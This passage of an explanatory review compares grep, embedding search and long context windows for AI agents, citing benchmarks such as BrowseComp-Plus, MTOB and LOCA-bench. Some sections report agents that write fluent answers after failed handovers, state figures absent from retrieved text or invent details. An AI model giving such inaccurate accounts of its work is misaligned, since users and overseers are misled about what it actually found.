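| Chronos, Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 83.6 | 80.2 | 81.9 | 89.7 | 92.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 94.0 | 72.4 |
| Chronos, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.6 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 81.9 | 83.6 | 87.9 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.2 | 44.0 | 37.1 | 32.8 | 81.9 | 44.0 |
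| Chronos, GPT-5.4 | 89.7 | 81.9 | 87.1 | 75.0 | 78.5 | 82.8 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 93.1 | 75.9 | 55.2 | 67.2 | – | – |
| Chronos, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.4 | 82.8 | 79.3 | 76.7 | 86.6 | 84.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 78.5 | 89.7 |
| Chronos, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.2 | 62.9 | 85.3 | 72.4 | 89.2 | 83.6 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.1 | 67.2 | 68.1 | 74.1 | 70.7 | 74.1 |

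With search results in the context, grep scored higher for all ten pairs of harness and model in the first experiment. Its smallest lead was two questions (76.7% to 75.0%), and its largest was 86.2% to 62.9%. The harness mattered about as much as the search tool. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93.1% in Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code.

When the results went to files, vector search led in five of the ten pairs. The grep score for GPT-5.4 in Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2%, although the search was the same. The agent had the extra task of opening a file and finding the relevant lines, which some combinations of model and harness did badly.

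Grep's win in every pair of the first experiment is hard to rely on, because vector search led in five of nine pairs in the second. Between the two experiments, the grep score for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose from 76.7% to 94.0%, and the score for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 55.2% to 81.9%. With 116 questions, chance alone would rarely produce differences that large, so something else about the set-up probably changed. Sen and colleagues report both sets of numbers without explaining the difference.

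Two features of the design also favoured grep. First, the answers were often dates, counts or preferences that appear word for word in the chats, and Sen and colleagues avoid claiming that grep beats vector search in general. Second, Chronos started every run with the 15 best vector results, even when the agent could then search only with grep, so half of the "grep" runs had help from embeddings. In these Chronos runs with grep, four of the five models did worst on questions that combined information from several sessions, as one would expect if missing one piece spoils the answer.

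Exact strings also matter in code. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested code retrieval on its own before giving the tools to agents. Given a description of a change to a program, the retriever had to rank the files that the change would edit. The paper's "grep" is mostly BM25, which ranks its results, unlike the real program. On the 604 development queries, embeddings had an nDCG@10 of 0.550, BM25 had 0.507, and rank fusion of the two had 0.609. On 539 queries held back until the end, the scores were 0.533, 0.432 and 0.551. Fusion beat embeddings alone both times, but by less on the held-back queries.

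They also found that some of embeddings' usual advantage comes from how researchers set up the comparison. Embedding models need short passages, and benchmarks often make BM25 use the same ones. When BM25 could index whole files, embeddings' lead on one set of cleanly written queries shrank from 0.121 to 0.034. Most of the remaining lead came from queries that didn't use the rare names found in the code. When a language model guessed likely function and file names and added them to the query, BM25 matched or beat embeddings. An agent does something similar whenever it picks its own search terms, which probably helps explain why coding agents do well with plain grep.

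Predicting which method suits a query and running only that one would take less computation. Xue and colleagues built about 30 selectors that do this and tested the most promising one on the held-back queries, where it improved on fusion by 0.005. A perfect selector would have gained 0.077. So running both searches every time is the safer choice for now.

For actual agents, the search tool mattered much less. On 96 tasks, one agent's rate of picking exactly the right files varied by about 4 percentage points at most, whether it had a shell with grep, a word index or an embedding index. On a subset of 30 tasks, the score varied between 3% and 30% when the model or its set-up changed. The small effect of the search tool is hard to reconcile with the large differences between tools in Chronos and Claude Code, unless agents can compensate for a weak tool more easily in code, where they can guess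 names.

### BrowseComp-Plus

Agents that search the live web are hard to compare because the pages and the search engine's ranking keep changing. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so testers can change the retriever and keep everything else the same.

Chen and colleagues started from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that take persistent searching to find. They used OpenAI's o3 to look for web pages that support each part of each answer, and 14 student annotators spent over 400 hours checking and completing the evidence. The researchers kept 830 questions, with about six supporting documents each. To make the search hard, they split every question into simpler queries and added the web pages that a search engine returned for those queries, about 76 misleading documents per question.

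At launch in August 2025, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with BM25 and 70.1% with an embedding model from the Qwen3 family. It also needed slightly fewer searches with the embedding model, an average of 21.7 instead of 23.2. GPT-4.1, which searched only about ten times per question, improved from 14.6% to 35.4%. Even a version of Search-R1 with 32 billion weights, trained specifically for search, scored only 3.9% with BM25. In these runs, each search returned only the first 512 tokens of five documents. For 13.5% of the questions, none of the documents containing the answer had it in their first 512 tokens, so the scores partly reflect the decision to limit how much text a search returned.

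Embeddings won here by a wide margin, the reverse of the first grep experiment. This is probably because a BrowseComp question may describe a person by five characteristics and never give a name, so the agent has no distinctive string to search for. Even so, an agent may not need an index for this collection. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) gives an agent ordinary terminal tools to use on the raw documents, and Tamang and colleagues report that this raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus and lowered the cost.

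The launch scores are out of date, since both the models and the harnesses have changed. Vuong and colleagues claim the best results so far under controlled conditions. With each of three models, including GPT-5.4, their harness was more accurate than two other open-source harnesses on BrowseComp-Plus and two related benchmarks, one of which has 553 million documents.

The design searches whole passages but first shows the agent only a short snippet of each. An encoder finds 300 passages of up to 1,024 tokens, and a multi-vector model reranks them and keeps ten. The harness then gives the agent the best-matching snippet from each, about a tenth of the passage. If a snippet looks promising, the agent can ask for more of the document and receives the most relevant passage and the one before it. When a later search finds a snippet the agent has already seen, the harness replaces it with a short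 reference so that repeated results take up little room.

Small models remain far behind, even after training. In *CAFE* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights gave the exact answer to 4.4% of BrowseComp-Plus questions. Fine-tuning on examples raised this to 5.3%, reinforcement learning to 6.8%, and the paper's own training method to 7.7%.

### Where the loop fails

Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, classified 1,621 failed answers by cause. They had four models answer 720 questions about 15 Python projects using two setups. In the first, an agent searched an embedding index. In the second, an agent planned the work and delegated the searching to another agent, which used grep-like tools and sent back a summary. The indexed setup answered 65.2% of questions correctly and the delegated setup 46.2%. The setups differed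 in both tools and organisation, so the gap doesn't show that embeddings work better than grep.

In 53.6% of the indexed agent's failures, it never found the right file. It averaged 12.6 tool calls in these runs but kept searching in ways that did not work. Across all runs, longer searches had lower success rates, partly because hard questions take longer. The agent never produced an answer in 2.9% of failures with the index and 13.5% with delegation.

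Stopping too early was a separate problem. In 18.1% of its failures, the indexed agent gave a confident answer after reading little or nothing. The FEVER agent that skipped half of its searches made the same mistake at the first step. In 14.9% of its failures, the indexed agent claimed that the code in question didn't exist. A search may return nothing useful only because the query was bad, but an agent can easily treat that result as proof that what it was looking for doesn't exist.

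Agents also accept the first plausible page they find. In almost half of its failures (48.2%), the indexed agent described the wrong piece of code or the wrong mechanism. Searching more does not automatically fix this, because each search adds more plausible text. In the tests on the state accounts, the agent that could repeatedly query an embedding index usually retrieved something relevant, but it also gave 21 answers with figures that were not in the text it had retrieved, more than any of the other six systems.

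Delegation added a new way to fail. In 41.8% of the delegated version's failures, the planner and the searching agent did not pass on or use a result. The planner still wrote a fluent answer in 91% of these cases, so the user would rarely have noticed.

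## How a long context window lets a model learn from whole documents

An agent that searches has to know what to search for. If the whole document is in the context, the model can use a passage it would not have thought to look up, such as the warm-up rule in the plate reader's manual. But processing a long context takes a lot of computation and memory, and a model with 80,000 tokens in its context doesn't necessarily use them as well as it would use 800.

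### What attention costs

A transformer connects distant parts of a text through its attention layers. In each layer, the model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token i with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values:

output_i = Σ w_ij · v_j, where w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

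Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sums run over all tokens up to i. The arithmetic resembles an embedding search without the top-k cutoff, since every earlier token gets some weight. The model repeats the comparison in several parallel "heads" in every layer, so a later layer can look for something that an earlier one found.

A text of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 of these comparisons per head. That is about 80,000 for a half page of 400 tokens and 3.2 billion for the 80,000-token manual, so 200 times as much text takes 40,000 times as many comparisons. The rest of the model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so total computation at first grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. In a model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers and 64 heads of dimension 128, attention takes about as much computation as everything else for a token that has roughly 50,000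 tokens before it.

Memory is the other cost. Each new token needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and the software stores them because recomputing them every time would be far slower. Suppose the same model has 8 sets of keys and values per layer (key-value heads), each of dimension 128, and stores every number in 2 bytes. One token then takes

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB

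where the first 2 counts the key and the value. The manual takes 26 GB, and a million tokens take about 330 GB, more than twice the 140 GB that the weights occupy. Storage grows only linearly with length, but each user with a different context needs a separate store.

The model already saves memory by having its 64 query heads share 8 key-value heads, a method called grouped-query attention. Without it, each token would take 2.6 MB. Storing each number in one byte instead of two cuts the total in half. Some models compress keys and values into shorter vectors, and others restrict attention in many layers to the last few thousand tokens. In sparse attention, which DeepSeek-V3.2 uses, each token attends to only a selection of earlier tokens. This mainly saves computation rather than memory, because the keys that one token skips must stay stored in case a later token needs them.

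### Kalamang and the grammar book

In February 2024, Pichai and Hassabis announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Our next-generation model*. Its context window held up to 1 million tokens, or over 700,000 words, compared with 32,000 tokens for Gemini 1.0. OpenAI and Anthropic offered models with million-token windows in 2025.

Google's most striking example was translation into Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. Tanzer and colleagues had built a Kalamang benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), in 2023. It supplies a linguist's reference grammar, a word list and some sentence pairs. *Cartridges* (2025), which uses MTOB to test compact representations of long contexts, reports 375 pairs. To provide a human comparison, Tanzer learned to translate Kalamang himself. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, he read the grammar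 for more than ten hours, then worked on the test over several weeks with access to the sentence pairs and the internet.

All the 2023 models did worse than Tanzer. Pichai and Hassabis reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the grammar in its context, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) describes the same results as worse than the human's. The measurement was weak in any case. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) points out that each test set had only 50 short, easy sentences and that the human could learn from the test as he went. In Google's evaluation, the human translator, who wasn't fluent in Kalamang, rated both his own translations and the model's.

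To find out what the model had learned from, Aycock and colleagues separated the book's example sentences and word pairs from its grammatical explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores are for 100 test sentences and use chrF++, a scale of 0 to 100 that measures how many character sequences and words a translation shares with a reference translation. Lengths count words and punctuation marks, so the model's own token counts would be higher.

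| Text in the context | Length, thousands | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99.6 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's explanations | 81.3 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples and word pairs | 18.3 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Five retrieved sentence pairs per word | 0.8 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| All of the book's sentence pairs, about 1,200 | 15.6 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
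| All of its sentence pairs, a word list and 400 more pairs | 29.4 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, a word list and 400 more pairs | 113.4 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

For translation into English, the book's examples alone worked as well as the whole book, with less than a fifth of the text. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone, but only 0.7 points higher when the sentence pairs included word-by-word glosses. The explanations alone still doubled the score compared with no text. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary because, across their prompts, the score rose with the share of test words that appeared in the prompt, and explanations added nothing significant beyond that.

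I would not go as far as "nothing" on this evidence, though most of the benefit clearly came from the examples.

Glosses label each word's grammatical role, so the prompt that nearly closed the gap still contained grammatical information. A regression over so few prompts could also miss a small effect.

Results for other languages mostly agree. In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), retrieving only the grammar excerpts relevant to each Manchu sentence cost far less than loading the whole book but helped little. In *Back to School* (2024), adding a grammar to a prompt that already had example sentences lowered the score for Chokwe from 28.1 to 26.5 and for Dinka from 25.5 to 24.1, but raised it for Chuvash from 22.9 to 26.6. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) cites a finding of modest gains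 at high cost across 16 languages.

### Applying written rules

Translation tests on Kalamang can't show whether models can follow grammatical rules, because real grammars mix rules with examples and few people can judge the translations. Petty and colleagues instead used pairs of invented languages. Their grammars consist of paired rules, such as one that puts the verb before its object in one language and after it in the other. The model gets the rules, the vocabulary and a sentence to translate, but no example translations. The grammar determines the correct answer exactly.

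GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, so it could apply rules it had only read. Accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards several thousand rules, about the size needed for a human language, and it also dropped for sentences of more than 20 words. Changing the word order made almost no difference. The usual errors were wrong words from the target vocabulary, invented words and words left untranslated, which suggests the model had more trouble looking things up in a long list than handling syntax.

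How the rules are presented also matters. *Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on translation from Xibe, spoken in China, and Chintang, spoken in Nepal. One prompt listed the dictionary entries and grammar rules that applied to the sentence. Another arranged the same rules as a step-by-step analysis, with blanks for the model to fill in as it combined words into phrases. On Chintang, the analysis raised the score of one small model, Gemma 4 E4B, by 11.9 points on chrF, a measure similar to the one above. Gains on Xibe were smaller.

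However, the analysis also showed how the words in each sentence relate to each other, and that information came from an annotated collection of sentences. An agent with only a grammar book would have to work out these relationships itself. When Pei and colleagues trained models to write such analyses, the models learned the format but often got the content wrong.

### Many-shot learning

Early prompts had room for only a few worked examples. A long context window can hold hundreds or thousands, and learning from that many is called many-shot in-context learning. Examples can convey conventions that nobody has written down, and a user can add or remove them without retraining the model. But the model has to process all the examples for each new prompt, unless the software has saved the keys and values computed from them.

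The Kalamang prompts with 1,200 or more sentence pairs are a many-shot test. More examples didn't always help. Translation into Kalamang scored 26.6 with all of the book's pairs in the prompt, but 38.9 with five retrieved pairs per word, which used a twentieth of the text. Translation into English scored almost the same either way. Adding a word list and then 400 more pairs to the full set raised scores by 14.1 points into Kalamang and 13.5 into English.

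Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's pairs, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. They compared it with Gemini, which had the same pairs in its context. NLLB scored higher when translating into Kalamang (34.2 against 26.6) but lower when translating into English (28.6 against 33.1), where Gemini's general command of English probably helped. Someone with thousands of sentences to translate in one direction may therefore do better with a small trained model, while an agent that needs only a few translations during a task can read the examples.

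### Why a long input can fail

Developers often test long context windows by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking the model to find it. Gemini 1.5 Pro found the sentence 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens, according to Pichai and Hassabis. This is easy if the sentence stands out and the question repeats its words. Models do worse when the question and the passage have few words in common. For example, a user who asks why the plate reader rejected a command needs the passage about the lamp, which may not mention the command or its rejection.

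In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models used a passage best when it was at the beginning or end of the context and worst when it was in the middle. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, therefore made the evidence as easy to find as they could. They put everything needed to solve a problem at the start, the question at the end, and essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word.

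With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with the short versions. Replacing the padding essays with blank spaces made the drop smaller but didn't eliminate it. In one case, the model correctly worked out that x2 was 100 and that x3 was x2 + 46, then concluded that it couldn't determine x3.

Du and colleagues then masked the filler, so that the attention layers could use only the evidence and the question. A transformer also encodes each token's position, so the remaining difference from a short prompt was the distance between the evidence and the question. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of fifty still fell from 97% to 47% with 30,000 masked tokens. They relate this drop to earlier work suggesting that training leaves models biased towards some positions.

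Larger models' scores fell much less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums, 1 point on the multiple-choice problems and 7 on school mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on the mathematics. These results show that length alone can reduce performance, but all the models date from early 2025 or before, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a 2026 model. Agents face a related problem because their context grows as they work. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy often levelled off or fell as the context grew.

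A simple remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant evidence and then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only that evidence. This raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7% on school math problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler. The method depends on the model finding the relevant evidence.

### Reading everything or retrieving a part

Five passages of 400 tokens total 2,000 tokens, a fortieth of the plate reader's manual. If many users ask about the same manual, the software can store the manual's keys and values instead of processing it again for each question. They still take up 26 GB, and every token of every answer still attends to the whole manual.

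On accuracy, the two approaches trade one kind of error for another. Retrieval may lose the evidence, and a long input may make the model use it badly. Du and colleagues' results for GPT-4o on RULER, a long-context benchmark, give a rough idea of the exchange rate. On its harder set of document questions, GPT-4o scored 63.2% with 128,000 tokens of input and 71.2% with 4,000. Suppose a retriever cuts the input from the longer to the shorter length, finds all the evidence with probability r, and the model always fails when some is missing. Retrieval is then more accurate only if

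0.712 · r > 0.632, so r > 0.89

On the easier set, where the scores were 88.2% and 90.4%, r would have to exceed 0.98. If the searches are independent, a retriever that finds each of two necessary documents with probability 0.9 finds both only 81% of the time, so it would lose on both sets. This calculation slightly underestimates retrieval, since a model can sometimes answer from its weights.

Retrieval suits questions whose answer is in one recognisable place, while reading everything works better when the evidence is scattered or hard to name in advance. Checking whether a manual contradicts itself, for example, requires reading all of it. LIMIT was another case, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had no trouble with 46 documents in its prompt while embedding searches missed most of the right pairs. Kalamang is an exception. Knowledge of the language is spread over the whole book, but each sentence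 needs only a few words of it, and 800 tokens of well-chosen examples matched or beat all 99,600.

The wider literature hasn't established whether long context or retrieval works better. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which long context was more accurate when resources allowed, while retrieval needed fewer resources. It also cites later studies that contradict each other.

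### Opening documents as needed

An agent can also keep the document on disk and open parts of it. He et al. compared several ways of doing this on questions about novels. In one, the agent had only the text file and ordinary tools. In another, it also had an index that briefly described each chapter or 4,000-word section, so it could check the index before opening a section. Some runs used a conventional retriever with reranking instead.

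On a single book, Codex with GPT-5.4 mini gained nothing measurable from the index. It searched the file for names in the question and read the text around the matches. In a simpler harness called Pi, the same model scored 71.6 on open English questions with the plain file, 72.6 with the index and 62.1 with the retriever. On Chinese questions, the three scores were within two points of each other. No run put the whole book in the prompt, so the comparison doesn't test that approach.

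The index mattered more when He and colleagues put several books in one folder. They tested GPT-5.4 mini in Codex and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code on open questions, scored out of 100.

| Harness and language | Index | 5 books | 10 books | 20 books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, English | No | 65.7 | 57.7 | 25.7 |
| Codex, English | Yes | 70.8 | 58.2 | 46.2 |
| Claude Code, English | No | 58.2 | 41.3 | 30.1 |
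| Claude Code, English | Yes | 64.2 | 48.0 | 35.4 |
| Codex, Chinese | No | 69.8 | 21.4 | 4.3 |
| Codex, Chinese | Yes | 73.8 | 17.8 | 9.5 |
| Claude Code, Chinese | No | 73.0 | 55.0 | 49.9 |
| Claude Code, Chinese | Yes | 69.6 | 57.6 | 40.1 |

He and colleagues call the index decisive for large collections. Codex's results on English questions about 20 books fit this claim, but most of the other differences are small, and Claude Code did worse with the index on Chinese questions about 20 books. Agents given larger folders also had to answer more questions in the same run, so some of the decline may come from the longer run rather than the difficulty of finding the right book. The use of novels is another weakness, since models may remember famous ones from training. In some runs, the agent recognised a book even though the benchmark had renamed it.

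A more elaborate index kept descriptions of all sections in the context permanently, so that the agent could go straight to the right section. With 20 books, Codex scored 26.7 on the English questions with this index, about the same as with no index. He et al. attribute this to the descriptions, which took up the context space that the index was supposed to save.

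## How tool results accumulate during a task

An agent that opens parts of a document as needed still keeps those parts in its context. The context also gradually fills with file listings, command output, error messages, test results, and the agent's own plans. From this record, the agent can learn details of a particular system that no manual contains. But the model has to process it again at every step, and the model gets worse at using the record as the record gets longer.

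The length of the record depends on the kind of work. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded successful runs on three kinds of task. On average, fixing a fault in a software project took 19 rounds and 8,800 tokens, answering a hard search question took 30 rounds and 35,300 tokens, and office work with files and company tools took 58.5 rounds and 122,800 tokens. They kept only tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts, so harder tasks probably produce longer records.

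### Ruling out causes

Suppose the plate reader now works, but the third reading in every column is too high. The manual lists four possible causes: the samples, a scratched plate, the wrong plate type in the settings, or dirt that has landed on one of the eight lenses since the last calibration. Each lens measures one row. The agent turns the plate around and measures again. The high readings stay in the machine's third row, which now holds different samples, so neither the samples nor the plate is the cause. The plate type in the settings is correct. The remaining possibility is dirt on the lens for that row, and after a new calibration on an empty plate the readings are normal.

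The manual listed the possible causes, but only measurements on this machine could identify the right one. If eight causes are equally likely and each test rules out half of those remaining, three tests are enough. But each result is useful only in combination with the earlier ones, so an agent that loses the result of turning the plate will suspect the samples again.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLongBench*, tested this kind of deduction with a guessing game. After each wrong guess, the game compares the guessed item with the hidden one on every attribute, including whether a number should be higher or lower. The model gets a long record of play and has to find the item that fits all the feedback. With Pokémon as the items, GPT-4.1 found the answer in roughly 30–40% of the shorter records. When codes replaced the names and attributes, nearly all models scored close to zero.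 The models had apparently used their knowledge of Pokémon to make up for tracking the clues poorly. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### The cost of rereading

If each of 100 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the context ends at 200,000 tokens. But the model reads the whole history at every step, so in total it processes

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens

Prompt caching avoids most of this computation by storing the keys and values from one prompt and reusing them if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. Cached tokens cost roughly a tenth of the normal price, according to *Silent and Costly* (2026). In the example, 9.9 million of the tokens are repeats, which cost as much as 0.99 million new ones. Adding the 200,000 new tokens brings the bill to the equivalent of 1.19 million, a saving of 88%. Doubling the task from 100 steps to 200 would still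 multiply the bill by 3.7. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) reports actual savings of 41% to 80% over 500 agent sessions with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Because the cache match must be exact, editing an early part of the context makes the provider process everything after it again at full price. In *TokenPilot*, Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a long stream of tasks. A method that strips out low-value text reduced the input by a third, from 732 million tokens to 486 million, but the bill barely changed, from $81.52 to $81.69, because more tokens missed the cache. The score fell from 63.4 to 56.5. Keeping only the most recent turns reduced the bill to $13.70, with a score of 60.7.

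Caching doesn't shorten the context, so new tokens remain expensive to generate. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) estimated that, for three open models, generating a token costs 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token context window as with a 16,000-token one.

### LOCA-bench

In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tested how agents perform when their instructions stay the same but they have more to read. They used 15 realistic tasks, such as collecting the details of final exams from course pages and emails and entering them in a spreadsheet. Software generated versions of each task with more or fewer courses, messages and distractions. The lengths in the table are the number of tokens an agent would read if it looked just once at everything it needed. The actual context also includes instructions, reasoning and repeated calls. The scores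 are the percentage of the 75 test cases solved at each length.

| Model | Context window | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200,000 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
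| GLM-4.7 | 200,000 | 76.0 | 42.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260,000 | 74.7 | 38.7 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Five of the seven models exceed 70% at the shortest length, and none exceeds 22% at the longest. In relative terms, the gaps between models widen from about 32,000 tokens. The best score is 1.5 times the worst at 8,000 tokens, 2.2 times at 32,000 and nearly 8 times at 256,000. In percentage points, the gap is widest at 32,000 and then shrinks because every model does badly at longer lengths.

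Some of the decline came from the context exceeding the model's window. When that happened, the harness cut off the oldest part, and the agent had to call its tools again to recover what it had lost. Zeng and colleagues think this is largely why Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which have relatively small windows, made more tool calls than the others. But Gemini 3 Flash's score also fell, from 64.0% to 17.3%, even though its context fit within its window.

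The agents also stopped exploring too early. The number of tool calls levelled off from about 96,000 tokens, although there was more to read. One agent had to find certain products in a shop with more than 200. It fetched the first 100, found none that qualified and stopped. In another case, an agent correctly read a vibration value of 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46.

I don't think long contexts explain the whole decline. A larger version of a task usually has more items to process, and one mistake can fail the whole case. An agent that handles each item correctly 99% of the time gets all 10 items right in 90% of cases, but all 100 right in only 37%. The models are also from late 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how far a current model would get.

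### Removing old text

Zeng and colleagues also tried several ways to manage the context at the 128,000-token length.

| Change to the harness | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Delete old tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Delete old reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Show how much space is left | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
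| Let the agent keep notes in files | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Let the agent call tools from code | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

Many of these differences amount to only a few test cases, since each case is worth 1.3 points. Gemini's average run was also only half as long as the threshold for deletion and compaction, which means many of its runs probably never triggered either.

Truncation drops the oldest text and keeps the recent steps word for word. It needs no extra model call, but it selects text by age, so it may drop the agent's plan or the result that ruled out the samples in the plate-reader example. Deleting only old tool results loses less, since the agent keeps its reasoning and can often fetch the results again. *Slipstream* (2026) calls such rules brittle for long tasks, because details that looked incidental may become necessary later.

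Calling tools from code was the only change that clearly helped all three models. The agent writes a short program that goes through every page of products and returns only those that match, so the hundreds of others never enter the context. The program also continues to the last page, which prevents the early stopping in the shop example. But the agent won't notice anything unexpected that its program discards.

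### Compaction

In compaction, a model writes a summary of the history, and the harness replaces the history with that summary. Many harnesses do this well before the context window is full. To measure how much compaction hurts performance, Chen and colleagues stopped successful runs after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps and had one of twelve models reduce the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary and could take only as many steps as the successful run had left.

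On average, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks that it had previously solved in all three attempts. With the best summaries, which Claude Opus 5 wrote, it finished 68.5%. In search tasks, the success rate fell from 52.9% after an early compaction to 34.6% after a late one, but in coding tasks it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%.

Coding agents can recover much of the lost information because their work is in the files. With no history or summary, the agent completed 71.9% of coding tasks from the files as they stood at the 75% point. When it started from the original files with the same remaining steps, it completed 15.6%. A search agent changes no files, so its evidence is lost unless the summary includes it.

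The test is harsher than ordinary use because few harnesses would compact a 5,500-token coding history to a tenth of its length, and the step limit left no room to repeat lost work. Some runs might have failed under that limit even with their full history, so compaction may not account for all the failures.

Belcak and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Across software, search and long-document tasks, they found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost little or no accuracy when frequent compaction kept their contexts to roughly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens. Performance on software tasks didn't collapse even when the agent took at most one action per context. The agents could reread the original documents or files through a command line, which probably explains much of the difference. Compaction seems fairly safe when the agent can look up what it has lost, but much riskier when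 that information exists only in the history.

### Notes and sub-agents

Notes in files survive when the harness clears the context. The agent chooses what to write down, usually soon after finding it, and can reread the exact wording later. In LOCA-bench, notes helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash but not DeepSeek-V3.2. Anything an agent doesn't write down is lost, and some capable models don't write notes even when they have a tool for it. In *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 had a note tool for answering questions about books but never used it in 337 test cases.

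An agent can also save space by delegating. A sub-agent works in its own context and returns only a summary, so the main agent doesn't have to store dozens of search results. But the main agent also doesn't receive the details that the summary left out, and it can't easily check the work. Failed handovers were common in the code-question tests of Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues. In LOCA-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 34.0% of the 128,000-token cases in the plain harness and 26.7% in Anthropic's Claude Agent framework, which offers sub-agents. In some runs, the model started many sub-agents without the tools they needed, redid the work itself, and eventually invented some details. The framework also differs in other ways, so the whole drop can't be attributed to delegation.

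### Training agents to manage their context

A model can also learn what to keep. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains agents to write their own summaries while the most recent turns stay word for word, and *AutoCompact* (2026) trains them to choose a good moment for compaction. Training usually rewards success on the whole task. *RECAP* (2026) explains that this reward is a noisy signal for any single summary, because the outcome also depends on many later actions.

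Zhang and colleagues therefore rewarded well-placed, varied notes as well as correct answers. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model, on successful runs with notes added afterwards, then used reinforcement learning. The agent searched books of up to 2.5 million tokens but never held more than 20,000 tokens in its context. Its accuracy rose from 36.9% to 67.8%.

More than half of this gain came from learning the task in general. An agent trained only with reinforcement learning and limited to a single context window reached 55.0%. Letting that kind of agent continue across several windows gave 57.5%, and adding the fine-tuning on notes gave 66.3%.

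GLM-5.3, a model about a hundred times larger, scored 74.3% with the full book in its context and 69.3% as an agent that searched and kept notes. Giving the model the full book therefore still produced the best score, but running the test that way cost $1,270, compared with $48 for the small trained agent. GPT-5.5 scored 56.7% with the full book and only 13.1% in the agent harness, which suggests that the harness suited it badly.

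### Memory systems compared with the full history

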